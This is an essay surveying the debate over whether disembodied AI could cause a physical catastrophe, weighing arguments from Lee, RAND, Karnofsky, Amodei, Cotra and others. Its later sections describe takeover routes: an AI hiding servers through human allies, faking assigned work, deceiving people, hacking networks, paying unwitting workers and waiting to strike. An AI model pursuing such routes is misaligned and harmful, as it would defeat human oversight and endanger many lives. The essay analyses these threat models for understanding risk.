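# The assumption that AI needs a robot body to cause a physical catastrophe

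## What the assumption says

The embodiment assumption is the belief that an artificial intelligence (AI) must have its own robot body to cause a physical catastrophe. In conversation, people usually express it as a question, such as "How could a chatbot kill anyone if it has no hands?" Writers on the risks of AI have called this a mistake since at least 2007. Many of them explain it by saying that films and newspapers have taught the public to imagine AI as a human-shaped robot, which leads people to overlook what software could do without a body.

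Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a lay guide to AI far more intelligent than any human, gives a short form of the objection, which is that the machine, however clever, is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". If a hostile government asked it to invent weapons, the objection goes, the problem would be the government. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by someone who regularly meets people who hold the view, gives a fuller and stronger version. Its imagined speaker is calm because software confined to the internet has few ways to affect the real world, and because it would probably not turn on the people who keep its servers and power supply running. Someone who learns that hackers can black out a city may give up the first reason but keep the second, since an AI that did the same might cut off its own electricity.

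### Three claims in one

The usual complaint about the public combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that people picture a robot when they hear "AI" (the robot picture). A person can have this mental image whatever they believe about danger. The second is that people believe AI needs a robot body to cause a physical catastrophe (the embodiment assumption). The third is that the image or the belief makes people worry too little about AI that has no body. Discounting means judging a danger less likely or less serious because no robot takes part in it.

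Picturing AI as a robot is different from believing that it needs a robot body to cause a physical catastrophe. An AI researcher may think of the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, whenever a newspaper mentions AI, and still know that the systems in the article are programs. The person who asks about the chatbot's hands pictures the chatbot correctly, as text on a screen, but concludes that there is nothing to fear because there is no robot. A survey of how people picture AI therefore doesn't show whether they think it needs a robot body to be dangerous.

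The claim that the assumption makes people worry too little is harder to assess. Picturing a robot might well increase worry, since an armed metal figure is more frightening than a data centre. Someone who believes that AI needs a body might also worry a lot, because companies are building such bodies. "Too little" also implies that there is a right amount of worry. If AI does need a robot body to kill on a large scale, people who feel relaxed about chatbots have judged that danger about right. Researchers can ask people what they picture and believe, and can test by experiment whether a picture changes how much they worry. But whether people worry too little depends on how dangerous software is, which no survey of the public can settle.

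### The terms of the dispute

Disembodied AI is AI that runs as software on computers and has no machine body of its own, such as a spam filter. It is still physical. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's companion website, in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, they write that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. Both sides of the debate can accept this and use it to support their case, because software is already connected to other physical things and also depends on chips, buildings and a power supply that people maintain.

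In *The World as a Robot* (December 2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that companies would soon connect language models (the programs behind chatbots) to the wider world, starting with chores such as summarising emails, arguing with customer service about a refund and booking travel. All of these are now ordinary jobs for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or program code.

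Indirect action means causing physical effects through people, companies or machines that the AI does not own or inhabit. Someone who orders groceries on a phone acts indirectly in much the same sense, because a warehouse worker and a van driver move the groceries. They would deliver the same order if an AI agent had placed it.

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and power switches. At a town's waterworks, for example, the control system starts the pumps when the reservoir runs low. An AI that sent commands to that system would be moving water without a body of its own.

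A physical catastrophe is death or destruction on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be one. A stock-market crash or widespread false news would not, however many people it harmed, although either might help cause a catastrophe. A single fatal accident at a factory is physical harm, but it is too small to be a catastrophe. An example of software injuring somebody therefore refutes the idea that software cannot hurt anyone, but does not by itself refute the embodiment assumption.

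### AI and robotics

Much of the confusion comes from treating AI and robotics as one field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in early 2026, distinguishes AI, which is software, from robots, which are physical machines with sensors that take in information and actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel, that exert force on the world. Some systems are only AI, some are only robots, and some are both.

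Many robots are not intelligent in any interesting sense. The typical industrial robot follows a fixed script in a tightly controlled space, with very little sensory input and no learning. Factories were installing about 500,000 of them a year when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published its 2020 version of the same article. Hardly any robots look like people, either. Amazon uses more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses, according to *Are Robots the New Chatbots*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way. The memo describes mechanical arms that sort products and flat, wheeled machines that carry shelves.

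Most AI doesn't move anything. Search engines rank pages and insurers' programs estimate risks, and each produces a list or a number on a screen. But AI and robotics do overlap, and the overlap is growing. A driverless car is a robot that uses AI, and engineers increasingly use AI to control how robots, including humanoid ones, sense and move. People who defend the picture of AI as a robot can fairly cite this overlap.

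The line between software and a robot with a body is blurred in places. The philosopher Luciano Floridi divided AI agents into "soft" forms, such as apps and web bots, and "hard" forms, such as robots and driverless cars, but he counted smart watches as hard (Floridi 2017), and few people would call a watch a body. Schneier expected AI systems to take in information from sensors all around us and to control the environment through internet-connected devices, and in the title of his essay he treats the whole arrangement as a robot. An AI connected to a city's door locks, heating and pumps would have no identifiable body, but it would have both sensors and actuators, the parts that distinguish a robot from mere software according to the encyclopedia.

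This is why the words "of its own" matter in the definition of the embodiment assumption. Almost nobody disputes that AI needs some machine or some person in order to affect the physical world. The dispute is over whether the machine has to be a robot that the AI inhabits. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, says that a computer crash is a nuisance on a laptop, but that a failure matters far more when AI controls a car, an aircraft, a pacemaker, a power grid or a trading system. One could just about call the car or the aircraft the AI's body. A pacemaker or a power grid is a machine that somebody built for another purpose and then put under software control, and the trading system moves only money.

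### Who called it a mistake, and when

Yudkowsky was already mocking the assumption in 2007. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he challenged readers to explain why an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer built it a robot body. He blamed too narrow an idea of intelligence, not films. He complained that people hear "intelligence" and think of book learning, of the chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, and then say that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". If he was right, better newspaper illustrations would do little to correct the error.

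A few years later, writers criticised the robot image itself. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, opened *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an August 2014 article in The Conversation, by saying that the real risks look nothing like the Terminator. He wrote that the Terminator has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the one quality worth worrying about. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban began clearing up his readers' confusions about AI by telling them to "stop thinking of robots". He later repeated the point in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of an American business school, saying that AI is software that makes intelligent decisions and doesn't have to be a robot, although some people think it does.

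The Future of Life Institute listed the assumption as a myth in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published sometime between 2015, when a conference poll it cites took place, and February 2018, when it was reposted. The article starts with a newspaper headline in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots, the sort of story that editors illustrate with a picture of an armed robot. The institute said such stories combine up to three misconceptions: that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious, from machines turning evil, and from robots. Its own worry was a superhuman intelligence with goals that conflict with ours, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It also sympathised with roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who felt that the tabloids had demonised them.

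The institute, though, was correcting a claim about priorities, "Robots are the main concern," which differs from the embodiment assumption because a person can agree with it and still think software might do terrible things. Its only evidence that anybody is mistaken is headlines and pictures, which journalists and editors produced. The other early statements are no stronger on this point. Yudkowsky and Urban were correcting what they took their readers to think, and *Memetic Judo #2* reported conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy was more careful in 2020, calling it "probably fair to say" that robots cause more public concern while AI systems are likely to affect humanity more. The 2026 revision of that passage omits the comparison. These sources show that some people hold the assumption. Surveys are better evidence of how many do, especially those that record people's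 answers in their own words.

### Three views, and where they part

On one view, the sceptic is right for now, because software either has too little reach to kill on a large scale or depends too heavily on human workers to survive if it did. On this view, the danger becomes serious only when capable robots exist in large numbers.

The opposing view is that a body is useful but not necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer, and can get people to do the rest by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. *Memetic Judo #2* compares the AI to a human dictator, who could not invade another country alone either.

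A third group of critics dislikes robot pictures for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, part of a website about popular misconceptions, argues that such pictures mislead people about what AI is and reinforce stereotypes of sex and race. It also reminds editors that chatbots are computer programs and do not type. iMEdD Lab, a journalism website, has published a similar complaint that the "omnipresent humanoid robot" has little basis in reality, and that the way we represent AI affects how people design and use it. People can agree with all of this whether or not they think software might kill a million people.

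The first two views disagree about how much physical damage an attacker can do through networks and industrial control systems, and whether a blackout or a contaminated water supply could lead to mass death. They also disagree about whether people would carry out the dangerous steps of a plan for an employer they had never met, and whether anybody would notice in time. The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) takes a middle position, that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people but that this depends largely on humans deciding to give it executive power. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable AI could take such power itself, by hacking or by deceiving people.

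Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to keep themselves supplied with power, chips and repairs without human workers. An AI that aims to keep running has a reason not to harm the power-station staff it depends on until robots can replace them. This dependence doesn't protect people from an AI that causes a catastrophe by accident or is indifferent to its own survival.

The dispute over robot pictures depends on different facts: how often the news shows robots, whether seeing them changes what people believe, and whether people who picture robots discount the dangers of software. Even if software needs no body to cause a catastrophe, the critics may be wrong that robot pictures hide the danger, because people who picture robots may worry about software as much as everyone else does.

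## The case that AI without a body cannot cause a physical catastrophe

The embodiment assumption appears in its simplest form in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed and why, and two of those who disagreed mentioned AI's lack of a body. One dismissed takeover stories, saying that AI could take over only "if AI is given a physical presence". The other could not see why AI would want people extinct, or "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body".

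Neither remark explains why AI would need a body. The imagined speaker in *Memetic Judo #2* makes a stronger case, arguing that software has limited reach and needs people to keep it running. Other people in the survey made parts of the same argument. One wrote that "AI will always rely on humans," and another asked why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off".

Writers on technology have developed such hunches into arguments that are much harder to dismiss. There are roughly five, about physical work, the upkeep of machines, secrecy, the off switch and practical skill, and robots play a smaller part in them than one might expect.

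### Physical work

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee made the fullest case in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 article in Understanding AI. Lee sees no reason to doubt that computers will eventually match or exceed people at mental work, and he finds it plausible that AI will then speed up its own development. But he denies that this would lead to world domination, because controlling the world also takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them.

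Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission could be used to make a new kind of weapon. He could not build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The government eventually employed tens of thousands of people and spent billions of dollars on the work. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee expects an AI with an idea for a superweapon to have the same difficulty building it, and even more difficulty if it wanted to keep control of the weapon afterwards.

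The Szilard example is a good one, but it gives little support to the assumption that AI needs a body. Szilard had a body but lacked the factories, money and workforce to build a bomb, and a humanoid robot with the same idea would have lacked them too. He also helped get the bomb built by writing a letter, which software can do.

Lee applies the same reasoning to a scenario in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI takes over with microscopic self-copying machines. A scientific review in 2006 found that the feasibility of building things atom by atom "cannot be reliably predicted", and Lee knew of no meaningful progress since. The closest existing technology is computer chip manufacturing, where a single plant costs billions. If self-copying machines are possible at all, Lee expects the first ones to need large laboratories and many skilled engineers,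 which an AI without a body would struggle to assemble in secret.

These examples rest on the claim that people dominate the planet because they live in huge societies of specialists, each using tools that other specialists made, and that intelligence is of little use without such a society. Lee suggests that a modern person sent back 100,000 years would not come to rule the neighbouring Neanderthals, and that even an expert on modern weapons would starve or be killed by them long before making a gun.

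Economists call two things complements if each is of limited use without the other, as flour is without an oven. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording describes intelligence and physical work as complements. AI can write a perfect lesson plan, but pupils still benefit from a teacher in the room. A better controller can improve a production line, but the factory still needs its assembly equipment, which does not double in capability every few months. If intelligence and physical work are complements, adding intelligence to a fixed amount of physical work brings smaller and smaller gains.

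This argument concerns making things and ruling people. Destruction usually takes less work, since one arsonist can burn down a building that took a whole crew to construct. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI could conquer the world than to doubt that it could kill a great many people. Lee himself thinks an AI could conceivably trick someone in an existing laboratory into making a dangerous virus.

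Some people who take the danger seriously also accept the premise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that superhuman performance on mental tasks does not by itself make a system dangerous. They say its effective power also depends on how independently it operates, what resources it can use, what decisions people delegate to it and how it is connected to other systems. But they answer the objection that AI has no body by saying that a robot body is one of several channels of influence, alongside software connections, organisations and human operators. They agree with Lee that physical work is necessary, but not that a robot is.

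### Keeping the machines running

Lee next argues that even if an AI got its virus made, and the virus could kill everybody, the AI would still need people to look after its data centres. Large staffs keep electricity, mobile networks and online services running through constant repairs, though these services look automatic to the people who use them. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee writes, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that ran on it.

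Robots could not have taken over those jobs when Lee was writing. There were far fewer industrial robots than human workers, and nearly every robot did a single job in a single factory. Few if any could mend an overhead power line or replace a failed server. Robots also break down, so the ones doing repairs would need repair themselves. Lee thought capable robots might be doing a large share of physical work within a few decades, and that a takeover might become more plausible then. He expected the change to be slow enough for people to reconsider as it happened.

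Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie make the same argument in biological terms in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They say a superintelligent AI would recognise that it depends on people and try to preserve humanity, because people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". In their view, it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which they thought was a long way off.

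People depend on plants but still clear forests, because they don't need all of them. An AI that understood its dependence on human workers would likewise have a reason to spare enough engineers, miners and lorry drivers, but a disaster that killed several hundred million people might leave plenty. This dependence is therefore a much better argument against extinction than against a physical catastrophe in general.

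The argument also concerns motive, and does not show that an AI could not kill its maintainers. In Lee's own scenario, everyone dies before the servers fail.

Still, this is the only one of the five arguments in which robots are hard to replace. An AI can hire people to do almost any job, but if it killed everyone and meant to survive, machines would have to do the work. It would need an enormous number of repair robots across mines, chip factories and power stations, rather than a single robot body. The AI would not have to build them itself. RAND, an American research institute, has warned of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving hostile AI.

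### Somebody would notice

An AI that works through people needs them to stay silent, and Lee doubts that it could persuade them to. People trust old friends more than strangers, and a conversation in person is more persuasive than an email. An AI has no old friends and cannot meet anybody in person. It might trick gullible people into sending money or revealing confidential information, but a large project would require conspirators willing to work for months or years and hide what they were doing from their families.

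Lee went further in the comments below his Understanding AI article, where a reader had cited Holden Karnofsky's essay on how AI might overpower humanity. He asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, he argued, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will realise what they are making, and some will report it. A deserted Pacific island has no port or airport, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops might produce small arms, but a world war takes heavy equipment. Lee concluded that anyone other than a government who tried this would be noticed and stopped long before becoming a global threat.

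Long plans are fragile because each step adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose a plan has twenty steps that somebody might notice, and each has a 90 per cent chance of passing without alarm. The chance that all twenty pass is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a single discovery ends the plan, and both assumptions may be false. A supplier who finds an order odd may fill it anyway. An AI that can run many copies of itself could also attempt many plans.

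Another reader pointed out that people could help a rogue AI without knowing it. Workers in an Amazon warehouse follow computer instructions about what to pick and pack, so an AI inside the system could send goods wherever it liked. Lee found the example interesting but had trouble seeing how it could lead to taking over the world. Both have a point. Unwitting help makes ordinary tasks easier to keep secret, but an army would be harder to hide. The strength of Lee's objection largely depends on whether a catastrophe requires anything as conspicuous as an army.

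*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to the argument, before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a shorter version when he says "don't build one" to anyone worried about a malevolent and all-powerful computer.

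Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are weak. By definition, a superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. It could make money by trading, deceive people with faked voices and faces, and break into military networks, so nobody would have to grant it access. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, but doubt people would recognise the moment or agree on what to do. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory paused.

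Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a system better than people at everything relevant is also better at getting past checkpoints. The reply is weaker for an AI that is brilliant at programming but mediocre at running a conspiracy, and Lee's local officials remain a real obstacle to such a system. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before people could lose control of it: make long plans by itself, conceal what it does, slip past its supervisors, get into real-world systems and fend off attempts to switch it off. The list does not include having a body. A body would also do little to help an AI hide, since a robot buying laboratory equipment would attract more attention than an email.

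### The off switch

When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was asked in 2016 about AI causing extinction, he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He said they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential danger, though mainly because people might misuse it.

In 2015 hackers attacked computers that controlled part of Ukraine's power grid, and about 200,000 people lost electricity. Workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. On the advice of a cybersecurity expert, Lee lists this among the three most significant attacks of its kind in fifteen years, and he finds the list reassuring. He writes that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging, they would still be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat". He also wants operators to keep the computers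 that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, on separate networks controlled by people on site.

That calculation assumes that future attackers will have the same aims as past ones. The criminals who hit an American fuel pipeline in 2021, another case on Lee's list, wanted a ransom. The third case was a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, as its makers intended. Neither group was trying to kill as many people as possible, so the damage they did is a poor guide to what someone with that aim could do. The Ukrainian recovery is better evidence, because it shows how much manual controls help when the equipment still has them and the staff know how to use them.

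Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a system off is often practical and effective. It works when people spot the danger in time, can find and reach the machines responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. A program running in one known building easily meets those conditions. They are harder to meet when copies run in several countries, or when hospitals and banks depend on the system and have no backup. Timing also matters, because cutting the power would stop an AI from sending more commands to a pumping station but would not stop a disease that was already spreading between people.

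If the off switch protects us from AI without a body, it protects us from robots too. Somebody has to charge a robot's batteries, and people can disable the robot where it stands. An armed robot might defend the switch, which is the best reason to think a body would affect whether we could turn an AI off. But soldiers or guards whom an AI had deceived could also defend it.

### Skill that comes with practice

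Some knowledge is hard to write down. An experienced electrician can often tell what is wrong with a machine from its sound, and a new laboratory technician may follow the written method exactly and still fail until somebody demonstrates it in person. An AI that had read every manual might still lack much of the knowledge that industry depends on. It also could not speed up an experiment that requires waiting six months for a material to corrode.

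Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the published text of a talk, uses a related point against the idea that AI could improve itself at electronic speed. The speaker needed years of growing up, going to school and university, and living before being able to give the talk. Anyone who expects an electronic mind to redesign itself in moments must believe that the new version would not have to relearn everything at a human pace, through long conversations with human tutors. The talk is about how minds learn in general, so it supports the argument about manual skill only indirectly.

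Of the five arguments, this one is the closest to a claim that a body matters in itself. On this view, a mind that has never handled anything will be bad at planning physical work. This argument is also the easiest to answer, because an AI could hire people who already have the skills, just as an employer can hire a welder without knowing how to weld. An AI that cannot judge the work will hire badly and waste time, so the argument is a reason to expect delays and expensive mistakes, but not a reason to think the AI would need a body of its own.

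### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most systematic attempt to test such doubts. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by asking whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate, setting aside whether it would want to.

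They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. The last extends Lee's maintenance argument. Even after killing most people, the AI would have to keep working in a collapsed society to reach the survivors. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

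The nuclear scenario was the most reassuring. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, and the team judged that launching them all would probably still leave survivors. It found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction by this means. Disease was harder to dismiss. Even an illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, leaving the communities that cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying "we cannot rule out the possibility".

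The climate route surprised the sceptics most. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, but enough of certain much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, but acknowledged that AI's role was unclear. Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be immensely difficult to carry out.

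A physical catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and the difference matters most for nuclear war. Vermeer says a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic even though some people would survive. The RAND report considers three ways AI could bring one about, none of which involves a robot. A government might put AI into its chain of decision, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or falsified data, or it might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, most likely through computer networks. RAND did not show that any AI could do these things, but citing its nuclear finding as proof that software is harmless misreads it.

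The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, made a different criticism of the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to the three methods RAND had chosen. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. One reader replied that this changed the question, since RAND had asked about means of extinction, and another that the critics should have offered a concrete plan of their own. The second complaint is fair, but the Rotterdam example does show that the number of people a weapon can kill is a poor measure of the power it gives, although an AI would still need bombers or something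 that frightened people as much.

According to RAND's report, an AI would need "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics" to act physically in the disease scenario. People could therefore do the work instead of robots, as long as enough of them were left.

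## The case that software needs no body of its own

Someone working from home can hire a builder, pay a supplier abroad and shut down a machine in another country. The main argument against the embodiment assumption compares AI to this person. It has four steps:

1. A capable enough AI agent can do anything a person can do while working remotely on a computer.
2. People who work remotely already spend money, direct other people and control machines, and so cause physical effects at a distance.
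3. A capable enough AI agent can therefore cause the same effects without a body.
4. A body of its own would add little to the harm it could do.

### From the remote worker to the AI

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is better than the most capable people at most mental work. Such a system also has every interface available to someone working virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It could use them to order materials, give people directions or run experiments. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

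Amodei says that when he wrote, some of the strongest engineers he has ever met were already handing over almost all their coding to AI. Programming is remote work, but it seldom requires winning a stranger's trust, so we can't infer from this success how well AI would manage a building site or a conspiracy.

The second step is hard to dispute, since managers, investors and generals all get physical work done through other people. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This example makes the case look slightly stronger than it is, because the bosses already had gangs when they went to prison, and people outside knew and feared them. An AI starting from nothing would have to earn or buy that obedience.

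Remote workers also have a legal identity and a bank account, which software lacks. They can turn up in person if a client insists, and they can go to prison for fraud, which makes other people more willing to trust them. An AI would have to fake these things or borrow them from a human helper, so the third step holds only for an AI that can also do this.

In the fourth step, a single robot would give the AI only one more pair of hands, which would help little even if the AI couldn't hire thousands of people. A million robots would help much more. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his fears, but replies that AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics and build its own fleet of robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have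 never met.

### How much ability each version assumes

Writers who accept this argument disagree about how far beyond human ability the AI has to be. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* assumes the most. Its sixth chapter describes a hypothetical system with "cognitive superpowers", which Holden Karnofsky summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The system could design a better version of itself, hack into software worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly and plan better than anyone alive. It could also invent weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to defeat armies. These are all mental abilities, but somebody still has to make the weapons, and Lee's objections about factories and workers apply from that point on.

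In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said that developers might limit what an AI can do by keeping it off the internet or not giving it robotic arms. He expected these precautions to help only in the early stages, because a superintelligent system might trick its keepers into letting it out.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the chapter's starting point in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book. Bostrom had argued that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small addition to their mental abilities. Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Lee has the same doubt about his time traveller among the Neanderthals. If they are right, the versions of the case that depend on one brilliant machine are weakened most.

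Yudkowsky and Soares make two claims that assume very different levels of ability. The first compares AI with a remote worker or hacker and assumes only human skill. The second is that a superintelligent AI might not need robots at all, because "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" could be enough. This second claim assumes almost no physical help but enormous intelligence, since the AI would have to work out correctly what the assistants should make, without a large research staff.

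Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence, and relies on numbers instead. He imagines an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Using figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power that trained it could then run

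10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. Its owner could therefore run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. The result is only as good as the two assumptions. If a copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million of them, which is still a large workforce.

Amodei expects the computers used to train a powerful AI to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

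Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people, and so should worry about the AIs too. Unlike people on another planet, though, AIs run on computers that we could reach and switch off. Karnofsky recognises this, and says the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where their servers were safe from shutdown. Human allies could buy or rent it for them and make it look like any other business. Or the AIs could keep using a company's servers while faking the work they were supposed to be doing.

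From there he expects them to make money, develop weapons and build robots. He thinks people will probably have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons by then anyway. So his AIs start without bodies but later control robots. His scenario also depends on a great many copies cooperating against people, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

### What 10,000 copies could pay for

Far fewer copies are enough to show how indirect action might work. Suppose a hypothetical AI runs 10,000 copies of itself, and each earns $20 an hour from remote work around the clock.

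10,000 × $20 × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day

$4.8 million ÷ $200 = 24,000 people

The copies could pay 24,000 people $200 each a day. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says more generally that AI could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to do what it wanted in the physical world.

The sum leaves out a lot, including computing costs. If each copy cost $5 an hour to run, the daily profit would fall to $3.6 million, enough for 18,000 people. At $20 an hour, there would be no profit.

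The calculation also assumes that customers want 240,000 hours of this work every day and will pay $20 an hour for it. Its most damaging omission seems to be competition. If customers could rent a similar AI for little more than the cost of running it, the price would fall towards that cost. Karnofsky expects AIs to do the work of highly paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders. That work could command a higher price, but only as long as rival AIs could not do it equally well.

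Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks and employers ask for documents and some want to see a face. Karnofsky answers that nobody has to appear in person to rent servers from Amazon, and that an AI could pose as a customer or have a human ally sign up on its behalf. That may be enough for one account, but thousands of accounts would give banks many more chances to notice something odd. Paying 24,000 people a day would also leave records with banks and tax offices. Splitting the payments among many small companies would make the pattern harder to see, but each company would need a named owner.

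The last omission is whether people would knowingly help. Two hundred dollars will buy a day of driving or packing, but very few people would take it to help kill their neighbours. Most of the 24,000 would therefore have to be unaware of the purpose of their work, which limits them to jobs that look innocent. Karnofsky suggests that some people might help knowingly because of threats, or because the AIs promised to treat them well after taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model they had grown attached to, but those protests are weak evidence that people would commit crimes for a chatbot.

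An AI that solved all these problems would have the money and labour that Lee granted it in his thought experiment, but he would still ask where it was going to put the factory.

### Could an AI do without its maintainers?

Lee's maintenance argument, that an AI would stop working soon after it killed the people who look after its machines, is harder to answer. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, takes it seriously. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra forecasts when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without people, and thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years.

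In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AIs could manage without people. Cotra's test is whether AIs could do everything themselves, down to mining the quartz for new chips, if everybody died of a plague one day. She and Lee agree that AIs would seem to need this ability to carry out the full extinction of humanity. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that they will have it within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within twenty years, gives fifty years as his middle estimate, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

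They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks it is mainly their "brains", which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee points to their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use, however clever its software. Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of us might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that work by then, because it is profitable to automate, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

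Even if Lee is right about the date, an AI might wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system does not age, and so could plan over periods that people rarely think about. But waiting is risky, because companies retire their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and an AI that expected to be switched off next year could not count on having decades. People would also use the time to look for it.

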